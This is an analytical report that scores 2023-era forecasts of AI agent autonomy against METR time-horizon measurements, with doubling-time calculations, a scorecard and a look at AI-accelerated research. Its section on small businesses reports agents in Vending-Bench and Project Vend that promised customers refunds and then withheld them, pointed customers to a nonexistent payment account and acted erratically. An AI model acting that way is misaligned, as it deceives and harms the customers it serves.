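GitHub's rebuild of the software that runs its Copilot agent took longer and involved more people. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), it produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work, with support from a team. That engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

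Both projects would take a person many times longer than the several days Steinhardt specified. But people supervised both, and someone who supervises an agent for 11 days has many chances to redirect it. To count such a project towards the claim, a scorer would need a record of what the engineer told the agent and the length of the longest stretch of work between two corrections, neither of which can be worked out from the total number of lines.

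It is also unclear how much of a rewrite is one long task. Different agents can port different files at the same time, and to that extent the job resembles METR's thousand maths problems. But the parts have to work together, so some of the work depends on earlier steps. Steinhardt's essay anticipated this kind of success fairly well, since a port can be split into pieces and its progress can be measured automatically.

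These projects rule out one explanation for the weak results on real work, that agents fail just because a job is large. With a reliable check and a person available, agents could keep making progress on a very large job for weeks. The agent that misread its own failed experiment for Epoch had a much smaller job, but nothing alerted it to its mistake.

### Running a small business

Profit measures a business's success, but it comes late and gives little guidance about what to do next, so running a business is a useful middle case between a port and a research plan. It is also the closest thing to a test of Suleyman's claim that an agent would turn $100,000 into $1 million.

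Backlund and Petersson (2025) of Andon Labs built *Vending-Bench*, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day in rent. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the cash. Each step is easy, so the benchmark mostly tests whether the agent can keep acting sensibly over months of simulated time.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging a final net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who tried once. Its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. Agents typically failed by treating an order as delivered when it had not arrived, and then acting more and more strangely. One tried to close the business and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. These breakdowns did not cluster around the point where the agent's memory filled up, so a bigger memory alone would probably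 not have prevented them.

A harder version, *Vending-Bench 2* (Andon Labs, 2025), runs for a simulated year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000, sixteen times its starting money, but Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn around $63,000. Some of the profit came from behavior that might later hurt a real shop, such as promising a customer a refund and then deciding not to send it. Scoring only the final balance would reward such behavior.

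In *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs also had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose products, set prices and dealt with customers over the company's chat system, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves. The shop lost money. Customers talked Claude into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than they cost and passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks worth about $15. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

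A second phase, later in 2025, used newer models, better tools for tracking costs and stock, and a second agent as manager. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic credited much of this to the tools and to procedures that made the agent check prices and delivery times before it answered a customer. Staff still had to step in, and customers still talked the agents into bad deals.

The simulation leaves out most of what went wrong in the office, where customers enjoyed testing the agent and kept finding new ways to do it. The office shop was a single business with friendly owners, so its profit is weak evidence of how often such an agent would succeed. By November 2026, people were seriously asking agents to start businesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, mentions that the writer Ethan Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to start a profitable one. A proper trial would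 start many such businesses with the same amount of money, publish the accounts of all of them, and log every time a person stepped in.

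## Calculating whether the measurements run ahead of the projections

The calculation starts with METR's software horizons, which go back to GPT-4. Results from shops and freelance projects begin in 2025, too late to give a growth rate for the whole period since Steinhardt's guess.

The calculation starts from GPT-4's 50% time horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 and uses a target of 24 hours, or three eight-hour days. Steinhardt named the year 2030, so mid-2030 is a reasonable date for reaching the target. Using the end of 2030 instead would add about six months to each lead below.

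### The growth that Steinhardt's guess implies

Going from 4 minutes to 24 hours takes

log₂(1,440 / 4) = log₂(360) = 8.5 doublings.

March 2023 to June 2030 is 87 months, so the horizon would have to double every 87 / 8.5 = 10.2 months. This is just the steady rate that joins the two points, and Steinhardt never proposed it.

The table repeats the calculation for other readings of "several days". It also shows when AI would reach each target at 7 months per doubling, METR's original long-run estimate, and at 4.3 months, its January 2026 estimate for models since 2023.

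| Target | Doublings from 4 minutes | Months per doubling to arrive in mid-2030 | Arrival at 7 months per doubling | Arrival at 4.3 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (two working days) | 7.9 | 11.0 | October 2027 | January 2026 |
| 24 hours (three working days) | 8.5 | 10.2 | February 2028 | March 2026 |
| 40 hours (five working days) | 9.2 | 9.4 | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| 72 hours (three 24-hour days) | 10.1 | 8.6 | January 2029 | October 2026 |

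Every reading of Steinhardt's guess implies slower growth than METR's long-run trend, even the one that counts 24-hour days and so makes the target three times as long. So the guess was low even without the recent acceleration. Steinhardt couldn't have known this, because METR published its trend two years later, using some models that did not exist in 2023.

In 2023, Ngo gave a rate of tenfold growth in time horizon every 18 months, which is one doubling every 5.4 months. If growth at that rate starts from GPT-4's time horizon of 4 minutes, rather than from Ngo's own starting point of one second, the horizon reaches 24 hours in January 2027.

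The growth rate and the starting point must come from the same period. If METR's newest doubling time, 3.6 months, had held since GPT-4, the time horizon would have reached 24 hours in early October 2025. The longest horizon by then in the table of METR's results was GPT-5's, at under four hours.

### When agents reached 24 hours

A steady path from 4 minutes to 24 hours gives a value for any month along the way:

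horizon = 4 minutes × 2^(m / 10.2)

where *m* is the number of months since March 2023. To turn a gap into time, divide the measured horizon by the value on the path, take the logarithm to base 2, and multiply by 10.2 months. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a horizon of about 720 minutes when the path was at 43. That is 17 times as long, or 4.1 doublings, or three and a half years.

| Model | Date | Measured 50% horizon | Steady path to 24 hours | Difference |
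|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 7 minutes | 0.8 years behind |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 19 minutes | 1.4 years ahead |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 28 minutes | 2.5 years ahead |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 43 minutes | 3.5 years ahead |
| GPT-6 Astra (press figure) | November 2026 | about 40 hours | 79 minutes | 4.2 years ahead |

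Steinhardt's guess would have looked slightly too high at the end of 2023, which is a good reason not to judge a seven-year projection after eight months.

If the horizon grew steadily between the last two measurements, it passed 24 hours around July 2026, roughly four years before mid-2030. The press figure for GPT-6 Astra is the weakest evidence here, but without it the measurements still run ahead of the projection by a smaller margin. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was at the bottom of its 95% interval, 5.3 hours, and growth then fell back to one doubling every 7 months, agents would still reach 24 hours in May 2027, three years early.

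Whose work is timed could matter more. METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than newcomers on problems in their own code. If Steinhardt meant three days of an experienced employee's work, and the same ratio holds for long tasks, an agent would need a horizon of 120 to 432 hours on METR's scale. At four months per doubling, an agent would reach that between spring and the end of 2027.

A forecaster who knew and trusted the 7-month trend would have predicted February 2028, 28 months earlier than Steinhardt's date. Agents beat that date by another 19 months because growth sped up. More than half of the four-year error therefore comes from predicting slower growth than the long-run trend, and the rest comes from the acceleration, which a straight extrapolation would also have missed.

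The easy stretch below 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian identified explains little of the lead. If growth was steady between the later GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon probably passed 30 minutes around November 2024. That was 20 months after GPT-4, compared with 30 on the steady path. Going from 30 minutes to 24 hours then took about another 20 months instead of 57, so nearly four fifths of the lead arose after the horizon passed 30 minutes.

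The guess will count as correct only if the horizon on METR's tasks is between 16 and 40 hours at the end of 2030, which would require growth to stop almost immediately.

### How much of the lead survives at 80% success

GPT-4's 80% horizon was only 37 seconds. Reaching 24 hours by mid-2030 takes 11.2 doublings, or one every 7.8 months. The projection therefore requires faster growth at 80%, and the measurements are less impressive.

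After the March 2026 correction, METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 1 hour 10 minutes. The steady path for 80% success was at 14 minutes that month, so the model was a year and a half ahead of the path, compared with three and a half years at 50% success.

The 80% horizon has still grown faster than the projection requires, doubling every 5.1 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6. If that continues, agents will reach 24 hours around the end of 2027. Earlier ratios suggest a horizon of three to seven hours for GPT-6 Astra, and starting from there with doubling times of 3.6 to 5.1 months gives a date between mid-2027 and early 2028. Either way, agents would be about two and a half to three years early, but the lead at 80% is a forecast, unlike the lead at 50%, which is based on tested models.

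Naam's reconstruction, which converts scores on Epoch's capability index into METR's units, puts the 80% horizon much higher, at 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. If that is right, agents have already passed Steinhardt's figure at 80% success. But Naam's purpose was to show how badly such conversions fit real work. The 26.7 hours is 133 times Naam's central estimate for tasks inside OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, so those estimates are about 12 and 9 minutes. The steady path was at 25 minutes by then, so OpenAI's agents would have been about eight months behind the projection.

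That comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because the path starts from GPT-4's result on METR's tidy tasks, and GPT-4 would probably have managed less than 37 seconds on OpenAI's messier ones. Still, with an 80% horizon anywhere from 12 minutes to 26.7 hours, a scorer can't give a single lead in years for reliable work. The estimate based on METR's runs, a year and a half ahead in February 2026, is the most defensible because it uses the same kind of task for the starting point and the later measurement.

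### The same sum for run length

Steinhardt wrote about how long a system would run before a person had to step in, so the calculation needs repeating for run length. He estimated that the models of June 2023 could run for a few thousand tokens, or about 6 minutes of human thought. Reaching 24 hours from there takes 7.9 doublings in 84 months, or one every 10.6 months. At that steady rate, run length would reach 82 minutes of human thought by October 2026, or about 41,000 tokens of useful work.

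The ideal data would be a log of how long agents work between one correction by a person and the next. OpenAI's figures on its own researchers come fairly close. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in rose as follows:

| Human time of the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
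|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These results measure autonomy and success together, so they test Steinhardt's claim better than either measure would alone. Assuming the slope used earlier for freelance projects (0.6 in log-odds per doubling of task length), the length at which half of the attempts succeed without help grew from about 42 minutes to 2 hours 20 minutes in seven months. It doubled about every four months, close to the rate on METR's tasks. The October level is about eight months ahead of the steady path. If this growth continued, agents would reach 24 hours near the end of 2027, two and a half years early.

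However, OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over the period. Researchers may have learned which jobs to give an agent, which would raise the success rate even if the models had not improved. Naam also found slower growth inside OpenAI, so the four-month figure is best treated as the fast end of a range. Extrapolating the October results to 24-hour tasks suggests that an agent would finish about one in seven without help, well below half.

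OpenAI made a more generous claim about longer work in September 2026, when it announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is almost exactly the task length Steinhardt used. But "under human direction" could mean anything from one written brief to a correction every hour, and the work would count only if the system needed just the brief.

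Total running time is easier to find but much less useful, because it doesn't show how long each run lasted. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase, and that more than two thirds of researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents at once. Those 45.6 hours a day could come from four agents running for more than eleven hours each or from 91 half-hour runs. Some of the time may also go on runs that achieve nothing.

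Like the time horizon, the evidence on run length suggests that the measurements are ahead of the projections, but so far by months rather than years.

### Whether later forecasts were also too low

Steinhardt guessed without measurements. Later forecasters had METR's chart, and they still missed, though not always in the same direction.

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the best 50% horizon on software tasks at the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Reaching 24 hours by the deadline required a doubling every 5.8 months, and reaching 40 hours required one every 4.4 months.

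Later that month, METR published its estimate of a 4.3-month doubling time for models since 2023. By that estimate, Cotra had given only about a 20% chance that growth would continue at its recent pace.

Opus 4.6 came out in February, and on 5 March Cotra withdrew the forecast. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that it no longer seemed plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could measure it. A METR colleague had suggested that the time a large team needs might be a better guide to difficulty than the time one person needs. The two measures are similar for short tasks but could diverge quickly for tasks that take weeks, and Cotra thought this made it very hard to put an upper limit on the horizon.

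If agents passed 24 hours in July, the January median was about five months late. The March guess may turn out too high. A horizon of 100 hours is 1.3 doublings above the 40 hours in November, so at 3.6 months per doubling, agents would reach it in April 2027. Newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 may already be closer to 100 hours than GPT-6 Astra was.

*METR Time Horizons* forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but it had not appeared by November. The post had put growth at about tenfold a year, the same rate as the 3.6-month doubling time from Kinniment and colleagues.

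Forecasts for 2025 mostly erred the other way, by overestimating progress. In August 2025, Greenblatt wrote that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon at 50% success by that month. GPT-5 had just been measured at 2 hours 17 minutes. Agents passed 8 hours around the turn of the year, about five months later than in that fast scenario.

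*AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress by a wider margin. Its steepest curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. If that doubled every 3.6 to 5.1 months, it would reach four hours between August and November 2026, eight to eleven months late. A commenter on tdo's post noted a similar shortfall on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. The scenario projected a score of 85% by the end of August 2025, but the best score was about 75%.

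The *AI 2027* scenario looks too slow on a different quantity, the speed-up of AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic in late 2026 several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Greenblatt's forecast also looks too low on this quantity. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while METR estimated an overall speed-up of about 2 times.

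Forecasts based on the long-run trend were too low in 2026, and those that expected a sudden jump in 2025 were too high, so a scorer cannot correct them all by subtracting a constant bias. There are also few forecasts, and the forecasters read and influence one another, so their misses are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses.

### Whether AI-assisted research explains the error

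In 2023, Kokotajlo expected abilities sooner than Ngo did, partly because he thought AI systems would be speeding up AI research. The best evidence on this is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. The team did the work of roughly two and a half full-time employees. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

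METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had been twice as fast since October 2025 as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. The public part of its evidence came from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. AECI scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same scores give from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate what its models could do, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is an artifact, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

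The shape of the data is also open to argument. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude to redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that the data fit quite well with one large jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A jump with no change in growth rate would fit the public models alone, but it does not fit once the chart includes Anthropic's unreleased models. METR states that "Model 3 Early", one of the chart's anonymous points, was a version of Claude Mythos 5.2.

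The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR's guess that AI's share is 80% applies only to the current acceleration, and METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic credited the Mythos jump to human research. Rising revenue is another possible cause, because it pays for compute. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

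Outsiders can't check much of this because of Anthropic's redactions. According to METR, Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with full access might still have been uncertain.

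Even if METR is entirely right, the speed-up came too late to explain most of Steinhardt's error. GPT-5 was already two and a half years ahead of the steady path in August 2025, before the acceleration METR measured. If all progress from October 2025 to July 2026 had gone at half the pace, agents would have reached 24 hours nine months later, around April 2027, and Steinhardt's guess would still have been more than three years too late. AI-assisted research therefore accounts for at most about a fifth of the four-year lead, and probably less, because the estimate covers only one company and AI was not the only cause there.

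Three reports on work inside the companies fit this timing, placing most of AI's contribution in 2026, after agents had built up most of their lead. By Anthropic's index, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development work in February 2026 and 26% in August, where leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index relies partly on ratings by Claude. Researchers interviewed at OpenAI credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

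Kokotajlo's argument matters more for what comes next. Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the pace of researchers, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on training compute and on better algorithms. If compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

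research output = √(labor × experiment compute)

so two to three times the output from the same compute requires four to nine times the labor. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the equal weights are an assumption and people are poor judges of their own speed.

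If AI keeps multiplying research labor as it improves, the doubling time should shrink further, and the next measurements can test this. Going from the 40-hour horizon of November 2026 to 160 hours, or a month of full-time work, takes two doublings. At the current 3.6 months per doubling, agents would reach 160 hours in late June 2027. If the pace doubled again, they would reach it in early March.

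## Scoring a projection when agents are uneven

By late 2026, Steinhardt's guess of several days had come true about four years early for software but had not yet come true for most other work. Other forecasts are hard to score for the same reason. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* rates this "mostly false, though jagged capabilities make evaluation difficult", where "jagged" means much better at some tasks than at others.

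The table compares rough 50% time horizons for five kinds of work with the 24-hour target. The estimates come from different methods, so only the large gaps mean much.

| Kind of work | Rough 50% horizon, late 2026 | 24 hours reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that a program can score | 40 hours (press figure) | Yes |
| Paid freelance projects | 8 hours | Not yet |
| Research tasks inside OpenAI | 2 hours 20 minutes | Not yet |
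| Work through a computer's screen | 1 hour | Not yet |
| Judgment tasks, such as designing an AI evaluation | No figure in hours | Not yet |

METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so the real spread is probably wider than this.

### Which work should count

If only the best domain counts, Steinhardt's guess was too low. This rule suits a claim that something is possible, because one clear success settles it. It also suits some questions about risk, since a company worried about automated hacking cares little about the agent's unrelated skills. But companies train hardest on work that a program can check, so some domain will nearly always be far ahead of the rest, and scoring by that domain alone will make almost every forecast look too low.

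Counting only the weakest domain reverses the verdict, because agents have not yet met the target on judgment tasks. This rule makes sense for claims about whole jobs, where one missing skill can keep a person in the role, but it is far too strict in general. In the 2023 dialogue by Cotra and colleagues, Erdil mentioned reports that GPT-4 could hardly play tic-tac-toe. Under the weakest-domain rule, that alone would have been enough to score GPT-4 below a one-minute horizon.

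An average weighted by economic value is one possible compromise, but the result depends on the weights. With equal weights, the four horizons in the table average about 13 hours, which misses the target. With 60% of the weight on software and the rest split equally, they average just over 25 hours, which meets it. The type of average also matters. The geometric mean, which METR uses for human times, is 5 hours with equal weights and 14 hours with the extra weight on software. Both types of average leave out judgment tasks, which have no horizon.

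Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. In a review of forecasts for 2025 on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra found that hers had been somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on AI companies' revenue. Averaging those errors would have made her forecasts look more accurate than they were. Epoch AI similarly warns that its capability index may give a low score to a highly specialized model that is very capable in its own field.

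Scoring a projection by its stated conditions is fairest to the forecaster. Ngo predicted that by the end of 2025 AI would beat any human at writing down effective multi-step plans. When readers objected, he explained in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* that he meant an average over many domains, such as all the businesses that have hired the consulting firm McKinsey, rather than beating the best person in each. A scorer should accept a clarification like that if it came before the results, because a later one may just narrow the claim to the part that came true.

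Steinhardt attached his three conditions to his claims about where AI would have the most impact, not to his guess of several days. Scoring the guess by those conditions would mean judging it on software and mathematics, where it would be too low.

The remaining option is to score each domain separately, as Cotra did in August 2026 when checking ten forecasts made that January. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that mathematics was well ahead of those forecasts, video and logistics (such as planning a party) were roughly on track, and playing and designing games were a bit ahead. Separate scores don't give a single answer, so people can quote whichever domain supports their view. They also need a rule for partial success. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts. Its success rate is 48% if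 only full hits count and 57% if partial hits get half credit.

Scoring each domain separately is still the best default. The conditions stated in the projection should determine which domains the claim covers, and anyone who needs a single number can publish the domain weights next to it.

### How large an error is

For a threshold such as a 24-hour horizon, the simplest measure of error is the projected date minus the date agents reached it. For Steinhardt's guess, applied to software, that error is about four years.

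For a quantity that grows exponentially, the error in doublings is more useful, and it doesn't require agents to have reached any particular target:

error = log₂(measured value / projected value)

In November 2026, the steady path to Steinhardt's target was at 79 minutes, while the press figure for GPT-6 Astra was about 2,400 minutes, so the path was too low by 4.9 doublings. Ngo's rate of tenfold growth every 18 months, starting from GPT-4's 4 minutes, gives about 1,110 minutes for the same month, which is too low by 1.1 doublings.

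There are two ways to convert doublings into years, and people seldom say which they have used. The first applies the projection's rate of 10.2 months per doubling. At that rate, 4.9 doublings take 4.2 years, so the path would not have reached 40 hours until early 2031. The second compares when agents and the path each passed 79 minutes. Agents had done so by about March 2025, only 20 months before the path. Both figures are correct, but the first is two and a half times the second.

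Neither conversion measures how much more capable agents are than Steinhardt expected. Lewis points out that if ability were proportional to task length, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all earlier AI progress combined. On Epoch AI's index, by contrast, the best models have improved in a straight line since September 2024, at a rate Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year. The index's scale is arbitrary, so there is no way to tell whether an error of 14 points is larger than an error of two doublings.

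When a forecaster gives probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Steinhardt's essay includes two forecasts precise enough to score. He gave a 50% chance that a 2030 system would outperform the median mathematician at the University of California San Diego on five theorems picked at random from a combinatorics journal, and a 40% chance that a general-purpose model in 2030 could assemble a scale-model Ferrari by itself. If the first comes true and the second doesn't, the squared gaps are 0.25 and 0.16, and his score is their average, 0.205.

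Such a score means little without other forecasters' scores on the same questions. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* lists results from several forecasting contests. A score of 0.17 earned 31st place out of 842 in one contest, while a worse score of 0.20 earned 17th out of 1,002 in another, presumably because the questions were harder.

One ambiguous outcome can also change a score a lot. Cotra made ten forecasts for 2026, giving five tasks about an 80% chance and five harder ones about a 20% chance. If AI completes only the five likelier tasks, the score is 0.04. One of the harder tasks was to write a mathematics paper good enough for a top journal. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with formally checked results, but several people told Cotra that agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper. Cotra considered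 the forecast beaten "in spirit". Counting the task as completed worsens the score from 0.04 to 0.10.

The survey milestones are even harder to score this way, because the published answer for 2028 is a chance of "at least" 50%. If the milestone happens, the Brier score could be anything from 0 to 0.25.

### Why early verdicts lean one way

If agents pass a 2030 forecast's target before 2030, the forecast was too low. A forecast that looks too high can't be judged until 2030, because agents may still reach its target.

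This makes any early scorecard lopsided. Imagine 20 forecasts for 2030, half of which will turn out too low and half too high. If agents have passed three of the targets by 2026, the tally is three too low and none too high, even though the forecasters as a group had no bias. A scorecard should therefore list open claims along with settled ones, and give extra attention to forecasts whose deadlines have passed, since those could have failed in either direction.

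An early verdict also depends on the accuracy of the measurement behind it. If METR's own figure for GPT-6 Astra were well below the one reported in the press, the verdict on Steinhardt's guess might have to be changed back to "open."

### The scorecard

"Too low" again means that AI turned out more capable than projected. Confidence refers to the direction of the error, and a dash means there is no direction.

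| Claim | Domain | Evidence by December 2026 | Direction of error | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt: several days without steering | Software that a program can score | 50% horizon of about 40 hours | Too low, by about four years | Fairly high |
| Steinhardt: several days without steering | Other computer work | Horizons of about 1 to 8 hours | Open, leaning too low | Low |
| Steinhardt: models run experiments, people direct and judge | Machine-learning research | Agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI, but METR adopted none of their evaluation designs | Right about the division, probably too slow on the date | Medium |
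| Steinhardt: better than most mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems | Mathematics | Formally checked answers to more than a dozen open questions | Too low | Fairly high |
| Ngo: t-AGI steps | Most cognitive tasks | Results vary enormously by task | Too vague to score | – |
| Ngo: tenfold growth every 18 months | Software | Tenfold about every 16 months since GPT-4 | Slightly too low, within his own margin | Medium |
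| Ngo: best people still ahead on multi-day plans at the end of 2025 | Multi-day plans | Best software horizon of about five hours | Correct | High |
| Ngo: coherent five-minute films by the end of 2025 | Video | Cotra found no convincing four-minute example in August 2026 | Probably too high | Low |
| Kokotajlo: weeks and months soon after a reliable day | Diverse tasks | 80% horizon of perhaps three to seven hours, on software only | Condition not yet met | – |
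| Erdil: gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about five years | Mathematics | Gold in 2025 | Too low, by about three years | High |
| Erdil: AI cannot do everything an engineer does in 2030 | Engineering and research | Agents fail 75% of complex inference-coding tasks at OpenAI | Open | – |
| Suleyman: $100,000 into $1 million | Running a business | Small trials with no profit, and an unproven claim of success | Too vague to call too high | – |
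| Grace and colleagues: payment site and fine-tuning by 2028 | Software | Success on much longer software tasks | Probably too low | Medium |
| Grace and colleagues: replicating and writing a high-quality paper by about 2035 and 2042 | Research | Agents run experiments but misjudge some results | Open, leaning too low | Low |

Steinhardt's description of how people and AI would divide research work in 2030 fits late 2026 rather well. Agents run experiments and write them up, while people still choose the questions and catch the mistakes. If that arrangement lasts until 2030, he was right about the division and wrong only in expecting it to begin later. If agents also take over choosing the direction of research, he underestimated both how much they would do and how soon.

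Ngo's t-AGI steps fail as a scoring scale for a different reason. Agents have not reached them in order. He listed online errands as a one-hour task and developing a new app as a one-day task. By August 2026 agents were building apps, but Cotra couldn't confirm that any agent had organized a child's birthday party from start to finish. Agents are similarly uneven across long tasks, as the gap between the GDPval and Remote Labor Index results in 2025 showed. Fixing a list of tasks in advance could turn the steps into a test, but the score would depend mostly on which tasks were chosen.

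His dated predictions are more useful. He expected most of them to come true in about two years, but published them with a deadline of two and three-quarter years because other people would score them by different standards. The published date is the one to use. Even with the extra nine months, the film prediction looks too high, though Cotra's test was stricter because it allowed only a one-paragraph prompt.

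Kokotajlo's claim about a rapid rise needs a number for "very rapidly" before agents meet its condition, which is reliably doing a day's work on diverse tasks. At the current 3.6 months per doubling, going from an eight-hour day to a 40-hour week takes 8.4 months, and reaching a 160-hour month takes 15.6. If agents get from the day to the month in half that time or less after meeting the condition, it would be reasonable to call the claim correct. If they take the full 15.6 months, the trend has only continued. Kokotajlo's dates have moved later since 2023, when his median for AGI was 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives his median for the full automation of coding, a narrower milestone, as 2029.

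Erdil expected slower progress, and his specific predictions have so far been too low. Besides his forecast for the Olympiad gold, he predicted that individual AI companies would have revenue of around $30 billion a year in ten years. A review posted under the dialogue in early 2025 noted that OpenAI had made $4 billion in 2024 and that AI revenue was tripling each year, which would bring the company's revenue to about $30 billion in 2026, seven years early. Todd's figures for the industry show even faster growth since then. Erdil responded to the review by cutting his median for the automation of remote jobs from 40 years to 30. He did not cut it further because he thought progress on agency and on staying coherent over long tasks was still fairly close to what he had expected. His claim about engineers in 2030 depends on those abilities.

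Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously* says that AI is already passing Suleyman's business test. Build Fast with AI (2026) disagrees, citing a trial in which Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each, a computer, a bank account and a way to take payments. In 72 hours the models earned nothing from customers, while running them cost $2,833 and their purchases cost another $360. This is weak evidence that AI would fail Suleyman's test, which allows a few months and over 300 times as much money. A claim that AI has passed would need records of the starting money, the final profit, every human decision and all the failed attempts.

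Agents have managed some of the steps in between. Fortune (2026) describes a café where an agent advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, and a San Francisco shop whose agent hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers, but Suleyman's rules would allow that because they let a person sign the papers. The test's wording has also changed. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) quotes a January 2026 version that adds "legally" and leaves out the time limit of a few months. A scorer should use the 2023 wording, because an agent that took ten years to make the money would pass the later version.

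### Common scoring errors

The easiest mistake is to change the required success rate or the number of attempts allowed after seeing the result. Someone defending Steinhardt's guess can require 80% success, which cuts GPT-6 Astra's estimated horizon from about 40 hours to between three and seven. Allowing several attempts makes agents look better. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* accepted only single attempts, because engineers doing real work generally can't check their answers against the hidden tests. It therefore excluded the early score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified for OpenAI's o3, which was the best of five attempts.

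Judging a projection by one benchmark alone can produce a badly wrong verdict. On METR's tasks, the best horizon grew from one hour in February 2025 to more than five hours in November. Yet by the AI Futures Project's figures, the best SWE-bench Verified score made only about a fifth of the gain that *AI 2027* had projected by mid-2025, which on its own would suggest that agents had nearly stalled. Tests can also overstate what AI can do. Cotra noted that the milestones in the 2026 forecasts were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI than most work.

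A scorer can also easily mistake steered work for autonomous work. Several visual novels (story games in which the player picks from a few options) are marketed as almost entirely AI-made. Cotra's forecast required a game made from one paragraph of instructions, and Cotra suspected that most of these had needed more human help than that. As with the rewrite of Bun, a scorer needs the record of what people told the agent along the way, because the finished game doesn't show how much they helped.

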